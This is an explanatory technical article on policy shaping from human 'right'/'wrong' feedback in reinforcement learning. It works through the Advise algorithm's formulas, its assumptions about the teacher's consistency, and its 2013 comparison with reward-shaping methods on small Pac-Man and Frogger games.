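# Policy shaping from human feedback: the expert-consistent teacher and how the assumption was relaxed

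## Three ways to read a person's "right" or "wrong"

Policy shaping is a way to train a software agent using feedback from a person who watches it act and marks its actions "right" or "wrong". The agent treats each mark as evidence about which action is best in that situation, and combines this evidence with what it learns by trial and error. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) named the approach and introduced its first algorithm, Advise. The method belongs to interactive reinforcement learning, a field whose goal is to let people who aren't programmers teach machines.

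They tested it on two games, one of which was a miniature Pac-Man with a five-by-five grid, two food pellets and one ghost. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and it loses 1 point with every time step and 500 if the ghost catches it. A person watching the game might press a "right" button when the agent moves toward a pellet, press a "wrong" button when it moves toward the ghost, and occasionally look away and press nothing. Each "right" or "wrong" is a label, and whoever or whatever supplies the labels is the teacher, which may also be a program or a sensor. Unlike the points, the labels aren't part of the game, so a designer has to decide how the agent should interpret them.

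### Reinforcement learning in outline

A state is a full description of the situation. In this game, it includes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost, the direction the ghost faces, and which pellets remain. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward (the points) and moves to a new state. When the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over the long run, and an optimal action is one that such a policy would take. In this long-run total, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the value Griffith and colleagues used, a point that arrives two steps from now counts for about 0.98.

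The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and behaves well afterwards. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α is a learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 0, the step costs 1 point, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10. With α = 0.5 the new estimate is half of (−1 + 9.9), or 4.45. Repeated updates of this kind carry information about distant rewards back to the actions that lead to them.

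An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. Boltzmann exploration picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power Q(s, a)/τ, where a higher temperature τ makes the agent explore more. If two actions have estimated values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the first with probability 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.52 at τ = 10.

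The agent uses those probabilities to choose actions, but they do not measure how sure it can be, because the formula treats an estimate from a thousand trials the same as an estimate from one. Bayesian Q-learning tracks this uncertainty by keeping a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. It uses a normal distribution with unknown mean and precision, and updates the parameters after every step. To estimate how likely each action is to be the best, the program draws one value at random from each action's distribution, notes which action has the highest value, and repeats. If "left" wins 700 of 1,000 draws, the estimated probability that "left" is optimal is 0.7. Griffith and colleagues built on this method because it puts the agent's own experience into a form that can be combined with a person's opinion. Because the estimate is approximate and the method tends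 to explore too little, they added a correction and tuned it by hand.

### The label as points

The most common approach has been reward shaping with human labels, which turns each label into a reward. The program counts "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1 and adds the number to the points from the game. Because Q-learning passes rewards backward, a "right" raises the value of the marked action and of the earlier actions that led to it.

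Knox and Stone introduced the TAMER framework in 2009. As Najar and Chetouani (2020) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, the program converts the teacher's signals into numbers and fits a model that predicts how much reward the person would give for any action in any state. Because people respond late, it spreads each signal over the actions taken in a fixed window of time before the signal. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Knox and Stone later compared different discount factors for the predicted reward and found that zero worked better. With a discount factor of zero, the agent doesn't add up predicted rewards over future steps, so the prediction for each action serves as a direct estimate of how good that action is.

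The label can also be read as an estimate of long-run value. A program based on this reading adds the predicted praise, multiplied by a weight, to the Q-value and leaves the reward unchanged. Dorigo and Colombetti treated a trainer's signals in much the same way in 1994, when they shaped the behaviour of robots.

Both readings require converting "right" into points, but the label doesn't include a conversion rate. Griffith and colleagues had to find one by trial before they could compare reward shaping with their own method. They tried 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points per label and settled on 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for Frogger, a game in which the agent crosses a road between moving cars. The best rates differed this much even though the two games have almost the same scoring, with 500 points for success, 500 off for failure and 1 off per time step.

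A fixed rate is also hard to defend within a single game. Suppose the agent is about to win at Pac-Man. If it wastes two steps first, it loses 2 points for time and about 10 more through discounting. If it walks into the ghost, it loses 500 points and forgoes another 500. The teacher presses the same "wrong" button in both cases, but a number that fits the small mistake is far too small for the large one. Najar and Chetouani argue more generally that a Q-value includes how close the agent is to its goal, through the discount, while a label indicates only a local preference about one action. They therefore expect value shaping to have convergence problems as well.

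Reward shaping has a worse defect, which is that it can change the task. Take a corridor in which the goal lies three steps ahead of the agent and is worth 10 points, with no other reward and γ = 0.99. The teacher presses "right" whenever the agent steps forward and stays silent when it steps back. Every label is true. Let "right" be worth 1 point. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects

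1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 9.80 = 12.77.

An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects a point on every other step, and its total is

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.25.

The circling agent scores higher on the measure it has to maximise, even though it never reaches the goal. By the same arithmetic, the loop scores higher than the straight walk whenever "right" is worth more than about a fifth of a point. If the teacher had also pressed "wrong" at every backward step, at −1 each, the loop would have scored only 0.50 in total, less than the straight walk. So the teacher's silence on backward steps causes the problem, even when every label the teacher gives is correct.

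Griffith and colleagues saw something close to this in their experiments. With reward shaping, the agent could fall into endless loops when labels were infrequent or disagreed with the optimal policy. In Frogger this happened at any rate above 1 point per label, so they kept the rate low. In Pac-Man the loops did less damage, because the agent went back and forth between neighbouring cells only until the ghost came near and drove it off. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the best-known case, which involved no human labels. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress toward a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward over and over.

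A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Assign every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the corridor, let the potential be 0 at the starting square and 1 at the next. A step forward adds 0.99 to the reward. The step back subtracts 1, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later, so the loop adds nothing. The same cancellation holds over any path, because the potential added on arrival in a state is subtracted on departure. Over an endless path, only −Φ of the first state remains. (In a task that ends, a common convention sets the potential of the final state to zero, which gives the same result.) Every policy from a given start receives the same addition, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Conversely, Ng,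 Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward of any other form may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

A person with two buttons does not produce rewards of this form. The teacher would have to penalize each step back by exactly as much as they had rewarded the matching step forward, without ever missing a step. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that they said would turn arbitrary advice into a potential automatically. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method could change the optimal policy, and that the correction that restored the guarantee removed much of the method's benefit in their tests. The alternative from Behboudian and colleagues leaves the reward unchanged. It lets advice influence the choice of action, then gradually reduces that influence to zero.

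### The label as a statement about the best action

In the third reading, "right" means that the action just taken was the best one available, and "wrong" means that it was not. This reading defines policy shaping. The label is direct evidence about the policy, so nobody has to decide how many points it is worth. In Pac-Man, "wrong" can mean the same thing for the wasted step and for the collision, since neither was the best move. In the corridor, repeated praise for stepping forward raises the probability that it is the best action in that square, but adds no value to coming back for more praise. The agent does need an estimate of how often the teacher's labels are correct. Advise uses that estimate to turn the labels into a probability for each action, which it multiplies by the probability from Bayesian Q-learning.

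The idea grew out of earlier work on how people teach. Thomaz and Breazeal observed that people who had only a feedback channel also used it to tell the agent what to do next, and that the agent learned markedly better once they had a separate channel for such guidance. They also made negative feedback return the agent to its previous state, so the feedback worked partly as an instruction to undo the move. Knox and Stone reached a similar conclusion by comparing eight ways to combine predicted praise with a game's reward. The more successful methods acted directly on the choice of action, and performance fell the more a method interfered with the Q-value updates. Griffith and colleagues credit both lines of work but point out that each still converted the label into a reward or a value before using it, a step their own method drops.

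Whether they dropped it entirely was disputed from the start. Advise counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action, and a reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, argued in a published report that such a count is a value. The reply was that the count is used only to estimate the probability that the action is best, and never enters the sums of future reward inside the learning algorithm. That seems right, and it is the difference that matters for the corridor, because a count can make an agent overconfident about the best action in a square but cannot add reward for going around a loop.

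Later surveys have kept the distinction and refined it. Najar and Chetouani sort methods by whether advice enters at the reward, the value function, the policy or only the final decision, and they judge that policy shaping performs better overall. Their category of policy shaping is wider than the one used here, since it includes methods that turn labels into numbers and use them to bias the choice of action. The evidence for their judgement is also fairly thin. One of the comparisons they rely on, by Griffith and colleagues, used two small games and a program in place of a human teacher.

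Bahrpeyma classifies methods by what they do to the task's own reward, in a preprint that follows citations from a few founding papers and does not claim to be systematic. TAMER replaces that reward, while policy shaping and COACH leave it unchanged and guide the agent separately. COACH treats a label as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. In Bahrpeyma's view, the main theoretical contribution of this second family is the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the sense of a Markov decision process. But he places policy shaping among the methods without a formal guarantee of their own, and it cannot rely on the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which covers rewards that a designer adds to the task.

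An agent trained by policy shaping is therefore safe from loops of praise, but it reads labels as statements about which action is best, and a false label will steer it wrong if the agent trusts it enough. Sensible labels may also not be statements about the best action. Another of the NIPS reviewers described how a psychologist trains a rat to pull a chain, rewarding it first for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. An expert trainer of this kind deliberately stops praising actions that earned praise earlier, and "right" doesn't mean that the rat has found the best action until the final stage. Griffith and colleagues answered that such labels would still guide exploration, and that the agent's own learning would take over once the labels stopped. That may often be true, but it relies on the reward to correct what the labels got wrong. This raises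 the question of what a teacher must be like for an agent to benefit from reading "right" and "wrong" as statements about the best action.

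## How Advise turns labels into a policy, and what it assumes about the teacher

Each step in the arithmetic of Advise holds only for a certain kind of teacher. The arithmetic uses two numbers, the consistency C and the label balance Δ. C is the probability that a label agrees with the optimal policy. Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that one action has received in one state. Advise keeps a separate Δ for every action in every state, so a label in one Pac-Man position doesn't affect what the agent does in another.

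### The probability that one action is optimal

Suppose the agent has repeatedly moved left in a certain state, and the teacher has marked the move "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If moving left is optimal there, each "right" is a correct label, with probability C, and each "wrong" is an error, with probability 1 − C, so the sequence of labels has probability C^u (1 − C)^v. If moving left is not optimal, the "wrong" labels are the correct ones, and the probability is C^v (1 − C)^u.

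By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Griffith and colleagues start both hypotheses at one half, so the starting probabilities cancel:

P(optimal) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [ C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u ].

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves

P(optimal) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ), where Δ = u − v.

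With C = 0.8, the formula multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each "right" and divides them by 4 for each "wrong". A balance of 1 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Balances of 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.94 and 0.98.

Advise uses only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels an action receives. With C = 0.8, two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give a probability of 0.94 that the action is optimal, and so do ten "right" and eight "wrong". The second record suggests that C is not 0.8, because a teacher with that C would label an optimal action "wrong" eight or more times in fewer than one in fifty such runs, and would label a bad action "right" ten or more times even less often. But Advise takes C as an input and does not update it from the labels.

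The starting value of one half is also questionable. In a Pac-Man state with four moves, only one of them optimal, each move should start at one quarter. A single "right" label would then raise the move's probability of being optimal to 0.57, not 0.80.

### One optimal action per state

Griffith and colleagues accept that a state may have several optimal actions, but they assume that the teacher knows only one and tries to communicate it. So when the teacher labels moving left as correct, the label is also evidence against the other three moves. There are 16 ways to divide four actions into optimal and non-optimal, but only four of them have exactly one optimal action, so the program has four hypotheses to compare.

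Under the hypothesis that action a is the optimal one, the labels on a have probability C^u (1 − C)^v, and the labels on every other action have the swapped form. Multiplying these together and dropping the factors that all four hypotheses share leaves a weight for a:

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of the other actions' Δ).

If C = 0.8 and four actions have balances of +2, −1, 0 and 0, the first action's weight is 0.8² × 0.2⁻¹ = 3.2, and the others are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the program has to divide each weight by the total, 3.65. The table compares the result with the per-action formula, whose values also need scaling before the agent can use them to choose an action.

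| Label balance | Per-action formula | Per-action formula, scaled to sum to 1 | One optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.877 |
| −1 | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.234 | 0.055 |

The version with one optimal action has a simpler form, which the paper does not give. Dividing every weight by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the balances changes none of the proportions, and it turns the policy into

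π_F(a) = e^(wΔ(a)) / Σ e^(wΔ(b)), with w = ln( C / (1 − C) ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b in the state. This is a softmax, the same function as Boltzmann exploration, with the label balance in place of the Q-value. At C = 0.8 the weight w is 1.39, and the four actions above stand in the ratio 16 : ¼ : 1 : 1. At C = 0.55 it is only 0.20, so about seven net labels count for as much as one label at C = 0.8. At C = 0.5 the labels have no effect. Below 0.5 the weight is negative and praise counts against an action, which is correct for a teacher who is wrong more often than not.

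One of the NIPS reviewers objected that the two formulas contradict each other. Griffith and colleagues derive the per-action formula by stating that labels on other actions have no bearing on whether this one is optimal, but they include those labels in the next formula. The objection is a fair criticism of how the paper explains the formulas, but each formula is correct under its own assumption. Praise for one action is evidence against the others if only one can be optimal, but not if any number can be. Griffith and colleagues didn't answer this point directly, but they told another reviewer that Advise can work with either assumption. They preferred to assume a single optimal action because the agent then learns more from each label.

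Later researchers have used both versions. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) applied the per-action formula to labels from real people, and the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives it as the formula for Advise. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) starts from the version with one optimal action. The two versions can produce very different policies. Suppose the teacher keeps praising one of four actions and never labels the other three, and the agent's own learning favors none of the four. Under the per-action formula, each unlabeled action keeps a 0.5 probability of being optimal, so the agent never picks the praised action more than 40% of the time. Under the version with one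 optimal action, that share approaches 100% as the praise accumulates.

### Combining the labels with the agent's own experience

The agent also has an opinion of its own, the policy π_R that Bayesian Q-learning derives from the game's points. Advise multiplies the two policies action by action and scales the result to sum to 1:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a).

Suppose the agent's own experience gives the four actions probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.15, so it favours the second. Multiplying by the label policy from the table gives 0.78, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, and the agent now favours the first.

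Griffith and colleagues cite Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011) for this rule. *Combining probabilities* shows how to combine the estimates of several models that learned about the same quantity from independent data. Independence here is conditional, meaning that once we know which action is best, the labels must carry no further information about the points the agent has collected. Both policies also contain the starting probabilities, so the product counts them twice, which does no harm if every action starts out equally likely. Conditional independence is easier to violate. If a ghost happens to turn toward Pac-Man and catches him after a sensible move, a teacher who judges by results will press "wrong". The lost 500 points and the label then come from the same accident, but the product treats them as two independent pieces of evidence.

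A NIPS reviewer complained that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy already reflects its source's reliability, because an unreliable source produces a nearly flat distribution and multiplying by a flat distribution changes nothing. The arithmetic supports this for the labels. With the same labels but C = 0.55, the label policy flattens to 0.35, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.23, and the product still gives the agent's own preferred action the highest probability, 0.52.

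The reply is weaker for the agent's own estimates, because their reliability under Bayesian Q-learning depends on the hand-tuned correction, which Griffith and colleagues set at 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger. Cederborg and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration, whose probabilities don't measure uncertainty. The reviewer's complaint applies to their version, because its balance between labels and experience depends partly on a temperature of 1.5 that they had tuned without labels.

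Boltzmann exploration also sheds light on the dispute over whether Δ is really a value. If the agent's own policy is proportional to e^(Q/τ), then multiplying it by the softmax of Δ gives

π(a) ∝ e^( Q(a)/τ + wΔ(a) ).

The agent chooses as though every net "right" had added τw points to the Q-value, which is about 2 points at τ = 1.5 and C = 0.8, but this bonus doesn't enter the Q-value updates. Advise therefore closely resembles action biasing, a method Knox and Stone tested that adds a weighted sum of the labels to the Q-value when the agent picks an action. Griffith and colleagues acknowledged the similarity in their reply to the reviewers. In Advise, though, C and the temperature determine the weight, so nobody has to find it by trial and error.

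Surveys still disagree about how to classify Advise. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) groups it with techniques that use feedback as a reward, and describes the labels as the reward signal in an algorithm resembling policy gradient. Advise's formulas contain neither a reward nor a gradient, which supports Bahrpeyma's classification.

### What the formulas require of the teacher

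**Advise assumes that each label concerns the action just taken.** But people react late, and a "right" meant for one move may arrive after the next. Griffith and colleagues left the matching of labels to actions for future work. One reviewer suspected that delay explains much of people's apparent inconsistency, and thought that Advise's allowance for errors would help. It should help if the delays scatter labels at random, but it may not if a slow teacher's praise for one good move keeps landing on the same next move, because the error then repeats.

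Advise assumes that only one action is optimal and that the teacher has it in mind. Griffith and colleagues made this true in their small test games by changing the rewards. A person marked the optimal actions by hand, and where several tied for best, the program subtracted 10 points from all but one. A reviewer thought the assumption too strong and asked what would happen if a teacher wavered between two good actions. Griffith and colleagues replied that both would still rise above the rest, only more slowly. The softmax confirms this, since if two of four actions collect equal praise, each one's probability approaches one half. The case is harder if the teacher marks the second good action "wrong".

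Advise assumes that the teacher's errors are symmetric. A label is correct with probability C whether the action is good or bad, so one "right" and one "wrong" cancel. They would not cancel for a lenient teacher who marks good actions "right" 95% of the time but also marks bad ones "right" 40% of the time. A "wrong" from this teacher divides the odds that the action is good by 12, while a "right" multiplies them by only 2.4. If an action starts with a 50% chance of being good, one of each label lowers that chance to 17%, but the per-action formula still gives 50%. Leniency is a realistic concern because earlier studies that Cederborg and colleagues review found that people give more positive than negative feedback.

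Advise multiplies the probabilities of separate labels, which assumes that the teacher's errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, since a person who misjudges an action in some state once may well misjudge it there again.

**Advise assumes that C is known in advance and stays the same in every state and throughout training.** Yamagata and colleagues name two major limitations of Advise: C must be supplied in advance, and there can be only one teacher. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) more broadly criticizes methods that treat people as noisy but unbiased, because human interaction is personal, contextual and dynamic. A designer can give each person a different C, but a single number per person doesn't account for differences between situations or changes over time.

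Advise treats silence as uninformative. The feedback likelihood L is the probability that an action receives any label. In the derivation, each label contributes a factor of L and each silence a factor of 1 − L. These factors cancel only if the teacher is equally likely to label good and bad actions, which Advise assumes. If a teacher instead labels 90% of bad moves but only 50% of good ones, silence is five times as likely after a good move as after a bad one. Advise ignores this evidence, even though it is stronger than a "right" label at C = 0.8.

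**Advise assumes that labels don't depend on the learner's progress.** MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and found it false. Whether people marked a decision positively or negatively depended on how the learner was currently behaving. Their COACH algorithm allows for this by treating a label as a relative judgement, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, falls toward zero or below as the agent improves. In Advise, by contrast, old labels keep their full weight. If a teacher praises a mediocre move five times while the agent is clumsy, the labels favour that move over an unlabelled one by 1,024 to 1 at C = 0.8. The teacher must then give five "wrong" labels to cancel the praise.

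### Whether the teacher has to be optimal

The remaining assumption is that the teacher knows the right answer. Griffith and colleagues state this explicitly and attribute errors to noise in the feedback channel, between what the person means to communicate and what the agent receives. For example, the person may press the wrong button, or a speech recogniser may mishear a word. They set C strictly between 0 and 1, so labels can be wrong even though the teacher's knowledge is perfect.

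Feedback of this kind is expert-consistent, meaning that the labels agree with one fixed optimal policy. In the strict form they always agree, and C = 1. An agent could then always take the actions the teacher has confirmed and eliminate the ones marked wrong, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Advise assumes the noisy form, in which the labels agree except for random errors that are independent of the state, the action and the other labels. It therefore assumes an optimal teacher only in the sense that the teacher knows the optimal policy, since some labels can still be wrong.

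This fits a little awkwardly with the method's purpose of letting non-experts train machines, because the teacher in the model needs no knowledge of machine learning but has to be an expert at the game. The paper's wording also shifts, as Griffith and colleagues later say that the person could make a mistake. In a footnote, they distinguish consistency from confidence, since a teacher may be sure of every label and still have a low C.

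If one label in five is false, a single "right" is equally strong evidence whether the errors come from a faulty button or a mistaken teacher. The source of the errors matters when labels repeat. A teacher might be mistaken about one action in five and always give the same verdict on the same action. If the probability that an action is good starts at one half, this teacher's first "right" raises it to 0.80. Further labels leave it at 0.80, because the teacher would repeat the first verdict whether or not it was correct. The per-action formula gives 0.98 after three labels. After ten, it gives a chance of about one in a million that the action is bad, when the true chance is still one in five.

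Advise models error only as a rate at which labels flip independently, so it cannot represent systematic errors, in which the teacher repeats the same wrong label in the same situation. If the teacher makes such errors, Advise learns the mistaken policy and assigns it a higher probability as the labels accumulate.

### Why perfect consistency fails in the formula

The version with one optimal action can break if C is set to exactly 1, the natural value for a flawless teacher. Suppose two of the four actions have each received one "right". Each of those two has weight 1¹ × 0¹ = 0, and each unlabelled action has weight 1⁰ × 0² = 0. The weights sum to zero, so the program cannot divide by their sum to get a policy.

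This happens because the premises contradict each other. At C = 1 no label can be false, but if only one action can be optimal, at least one of the two "right" labels must be false. The teacher may not have made a mistake, since both actions could be equally good. The per-action formula still works here because it allows both actions to be optimal.

An estimate slightly below 1 avoids the zeros. At C = 0.999, the two praised actions each get a sensible probability of just under one half, but a single wrong label then changes the odds by a factor of 999. Griffith and colleagues exclude C = 1 from their model, yet they tested the program with an estimated consistency of 1.0 while a fifth of the labels were false. They don't explain how it handled contradictory labels.

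### Whether any consistency other than 0.5 is enough

Griffith and colleagues also argue that if L is above zero and C is not 0.5, the labels should eventually contain enough information for the agent to choose the optimal policy with probability 1.

The argument uses the law of large numbers. After n labels on each action, the optimal action has an average balance of (2C − 1)n and every other action has an average balance of −(2C − 1)n. At C = 0.8, ten labels on each action give averages of +6 and −6. The gap grows in proportion to n, while chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of n, so the optimal action eventually has the highest balance if C is above 0.5. If C is below 0.5, it eventually has the lowest balance, but w in the softmax is then negative, so it still gets the highest probability.

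Political theorists call the same reasoning a jury theorem. *Jury Theorems* states that the probability of a correct majority tends to one as the group grows, provided that the voters err independently and all have the same probability, above one half, of being right. In Advise, repeated labels on one action take the place of the votes. *Jury Theorems* also describes the independence assumption as highly problematic, and it is even less plausible when all the labels come from one person.

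The claim therefore requires both that C ≠ 0.5 and that the program's estimate of C is on the same side of 0.5 as the true value, though the estimate needn't be accurate. Any estimate above 0.5 gives the highest probability to the action with the largest balance, and its exact value only affects how high that probability is. If the true value is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.8, more labels increase the probability the agent assigns to a wrong action.

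C, the probability that a label is correct, must also be above 0.5 in every state, because a teacher can be right 80% of the time overall and still be wrong nearly every time in one corner of the board. In that corner, the labels lead the agent to the wrong move however long it trains. The policy the agent infers from the labels is the teacher's own, so it is optimal only if the teacher knows the best action and always judges by the same standard.

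The agent must also keep returning to each state, or it will stop receiving labels there. The version with one optimal action offers some protection against false labels. If they drive the agent away from the best action, it takes the others instead, and as those collect "wrong" labels, the best action's relative weight recovers. The product rule can undo that protection. If an action wins none of the random draws in Bayesian Q-learning, it gets a probability of zero, which makes the product zero too. As long as that estimate stands, no amount of praise will make the agent take the action.

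Even when all these conditions hold, Advise may need many labels before it strongly favours the better action. With ten labels on each of two actions, the average balances give odds of about 17 million to 1 for the better one at C = 0.8, but only 1.5 to 1 at C = 0.55. With a hundred labels on each, the odds at C = 0.55 are still only 55 to 1.

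## Random errors at a known rate

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher that met all of these conditions except perfection. It made errors at random, and the program received the error rate in advance. They compared Advise with three older methods that convert labels into points and therefore need a person to tune them.

### Action Biasing, Control Sharing and Reward Shaping

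All three were among the eight methods that Knox and Stone (2010) compared in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. In that study the person finished training before the agent began to learn from reward, so the agent started with a model of what the person would praise. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, let the person step in at any time, so they increased the influence of the feedback in situations the person had recently labelled and let it fade elsewhere. They also tested each method across a range of feedback weights. Action Biasing and Control Sharing were the most robust, both in driving a car up a hill and in balancing a pole on a cart.

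Griffith and colleagues rebuilt these methods with two tables. The first, H[s, a], stores the labels, counting each "right" as r points and each "wrong" as −r. The second, B[s, a], controls how much those points matter. It rises by a constant b whenever the action receives a label in that state and falls by a constant d at every other time step. With their settings, b = 1 and d = 0.001, the influence of a single label falls to zero after 1,000 steps.

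Reward Shaping adds the product of the two tables to the game's reward:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + B[s, a] · H[s, a].

Action Biasing leaves the reward alone and adds the same product to the Q-value, but only while the agent is choosing. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + B[s, a] · H[s, a].

Under Control Sharing, the agent has probability B[s, a], capped at 1, of taking the action with the highest entry in H. Otherwise it chooses as if there were no labels. One fresh label raises B to 1, so the agent follows the labels completely, whether the teacher is right 99% of the time or 55%. Changing r has no effect here because the same action still has the highest entry.

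Action Biasing is the method most similar to Advise. In the softmax form with Boltzmann exploration, Advise in effect adds τw to an action's Q-value for each net "right" label. If H is a running total of the labels, it equals rΔ, and Action Biasing adds B·r per net "right" label instead. The amount Advise adds shrinks as C approaches 0.5, whereas r in Action Biasing stays at the value the designer chose.

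Another difference from Advise is that the table B also grows with the number of labels. At r = 100, one "right" label adds 100 points to an action, but five in quick succession add about 5 × 500 = 2,500, which is five times the reward for winning the game. In Advise, five labels count for exactly five times as much as one.

### The 2013 experiments

Besides the small Pac-Man, Griffith and colleagues used a version of Frogger on a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. For both games, a person marked the best action in every state, and a program called an oracle computed labels from that list. The researchers had altered the rewards to leave only one optimal action per state, so the experiments don't test what happens when two moves are equally good.

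With the oracle, they could set L, the chance that an action receives a label, and C, the chance that the label is correct. They tried four combinations in each game and averaged 500 runs of 300 episodes, or plays of the game. Each score compares the total reward with that of Bayesian Q-learning without labels. A score of 0 means the labels made no difference, and 1 appears to mean the highest total the game allows.

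The published table contains a mistake. Under the heading "Reduced Consistency" it gives L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, which describes rare but flawless labels, and under "Reduced Frequency" it gives L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. The short version of the paper repeats this. The headings are very probably right and the pairs swapped, because the discussion cites the worst score, −2.87, as an example of reduced consistency. A separate test also showed Action Biasing falling far below the baseline in Pac-Man at C = 0.55, which fits the scores under that heading. With the pairs swapped back, the results are:

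| Setting | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward Shaping | Control Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
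| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Advise has the highest score in six of the eight rows. With perfect labels it beat the nearest rival by 0.19 in Pac-Man and 0.29 in Frogger, so its advantage doesn't come only from coping with errors. When 45% of the labels were false, Advise gained nothing, even though the oracle labelled every move. But it also lost almost nothing, while in Pac-Man all three rivals did worse than an agent that ignored the teacher.

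Advise clearly lost to Action Biasing in the moderate Pac-Man case, scoring 0.13 against 0.25. Griffith and colleagues explain that Action Biasing trusts the labels too much, but that labels were frequent enough here for the excess trust to do no harm. It gave the agent an extra push toward the goal without trapping it in a loop.

The comparison also favours Advise because Griffith and colleagues tuned the competing methods with perfect labels and kept those settings for the other three cases, but gave Advise the true C each time. They acknowledge that the competing methods might have done better with other settings, and they retested Action Biasing with 0, 500 and 1,000 points per label. In Pac-Man, 1,000 points worked well with moderate labels but very badly at C = 0.55, where 0 was best. They conclude that the right number of points depends on how consistent the teacher is.

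That conclusion is sound, but the test skips the small positive values that the softmax form would give for an unreliable teacher. At C = 0.55, Advise did no better than Action Biasing at 0 points, which is the same as learning without labels. Advise still has the advantage of discounting the labels without being retuned, provided that C is known.

Griffith and colleagues also tested the methods on a larger version of Frogger without retuning them. It had a six-by-six grid, four cars and 33,360 states. That was too many to label by hand, so they ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 episodes each and treated the action with the highest learned value as correct. With moderate labels, Advise still learned faster than the baseline, but the three rivals performed about the same as it did. The decay of B probably explains much of this. An agent can visit at most 3% of the states in the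 1,000 steps before a label's influence runs out, so most labels have expired by the time it returns to the states they apply to. Griffith and colleagues say that a slower decay and a larger B would restore the rivals' performance, but someone would have to find the new values by hand.

One of the NIPS reviewers thought the games seemed too easy, and another, who praised the paper, wanted a test with labels on fewer than 1% of actions. A third argued that an oracle with this much information could simply demonstrate the optimal policy, which would give the agent a far better start. Griffith and colleagues answered that people can often criticise a move more easily than they can play a whole game well. This is a reasonable defence of labels in general, but it doesn't apply to their ideal case, where the teacher comments correctly on every move and so has to know the whole policy.

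### When the estimated consistency is wrong

Advise still has one number to set, the estimated consistency. To test the effect of errors in this estimate, Griffith and colleagues ran the program with estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.55, keeping the true consistency at 0.8 and labelling half of all actions.

With the estimate of 0.55, the agent learned about as fast as it did without a teacher. At that estimate, it needs about seven net labels to reach the confidence that one should have given it. An underestimate above 0.5 wastes labels, but it doesn't point the agent toward a worse action.

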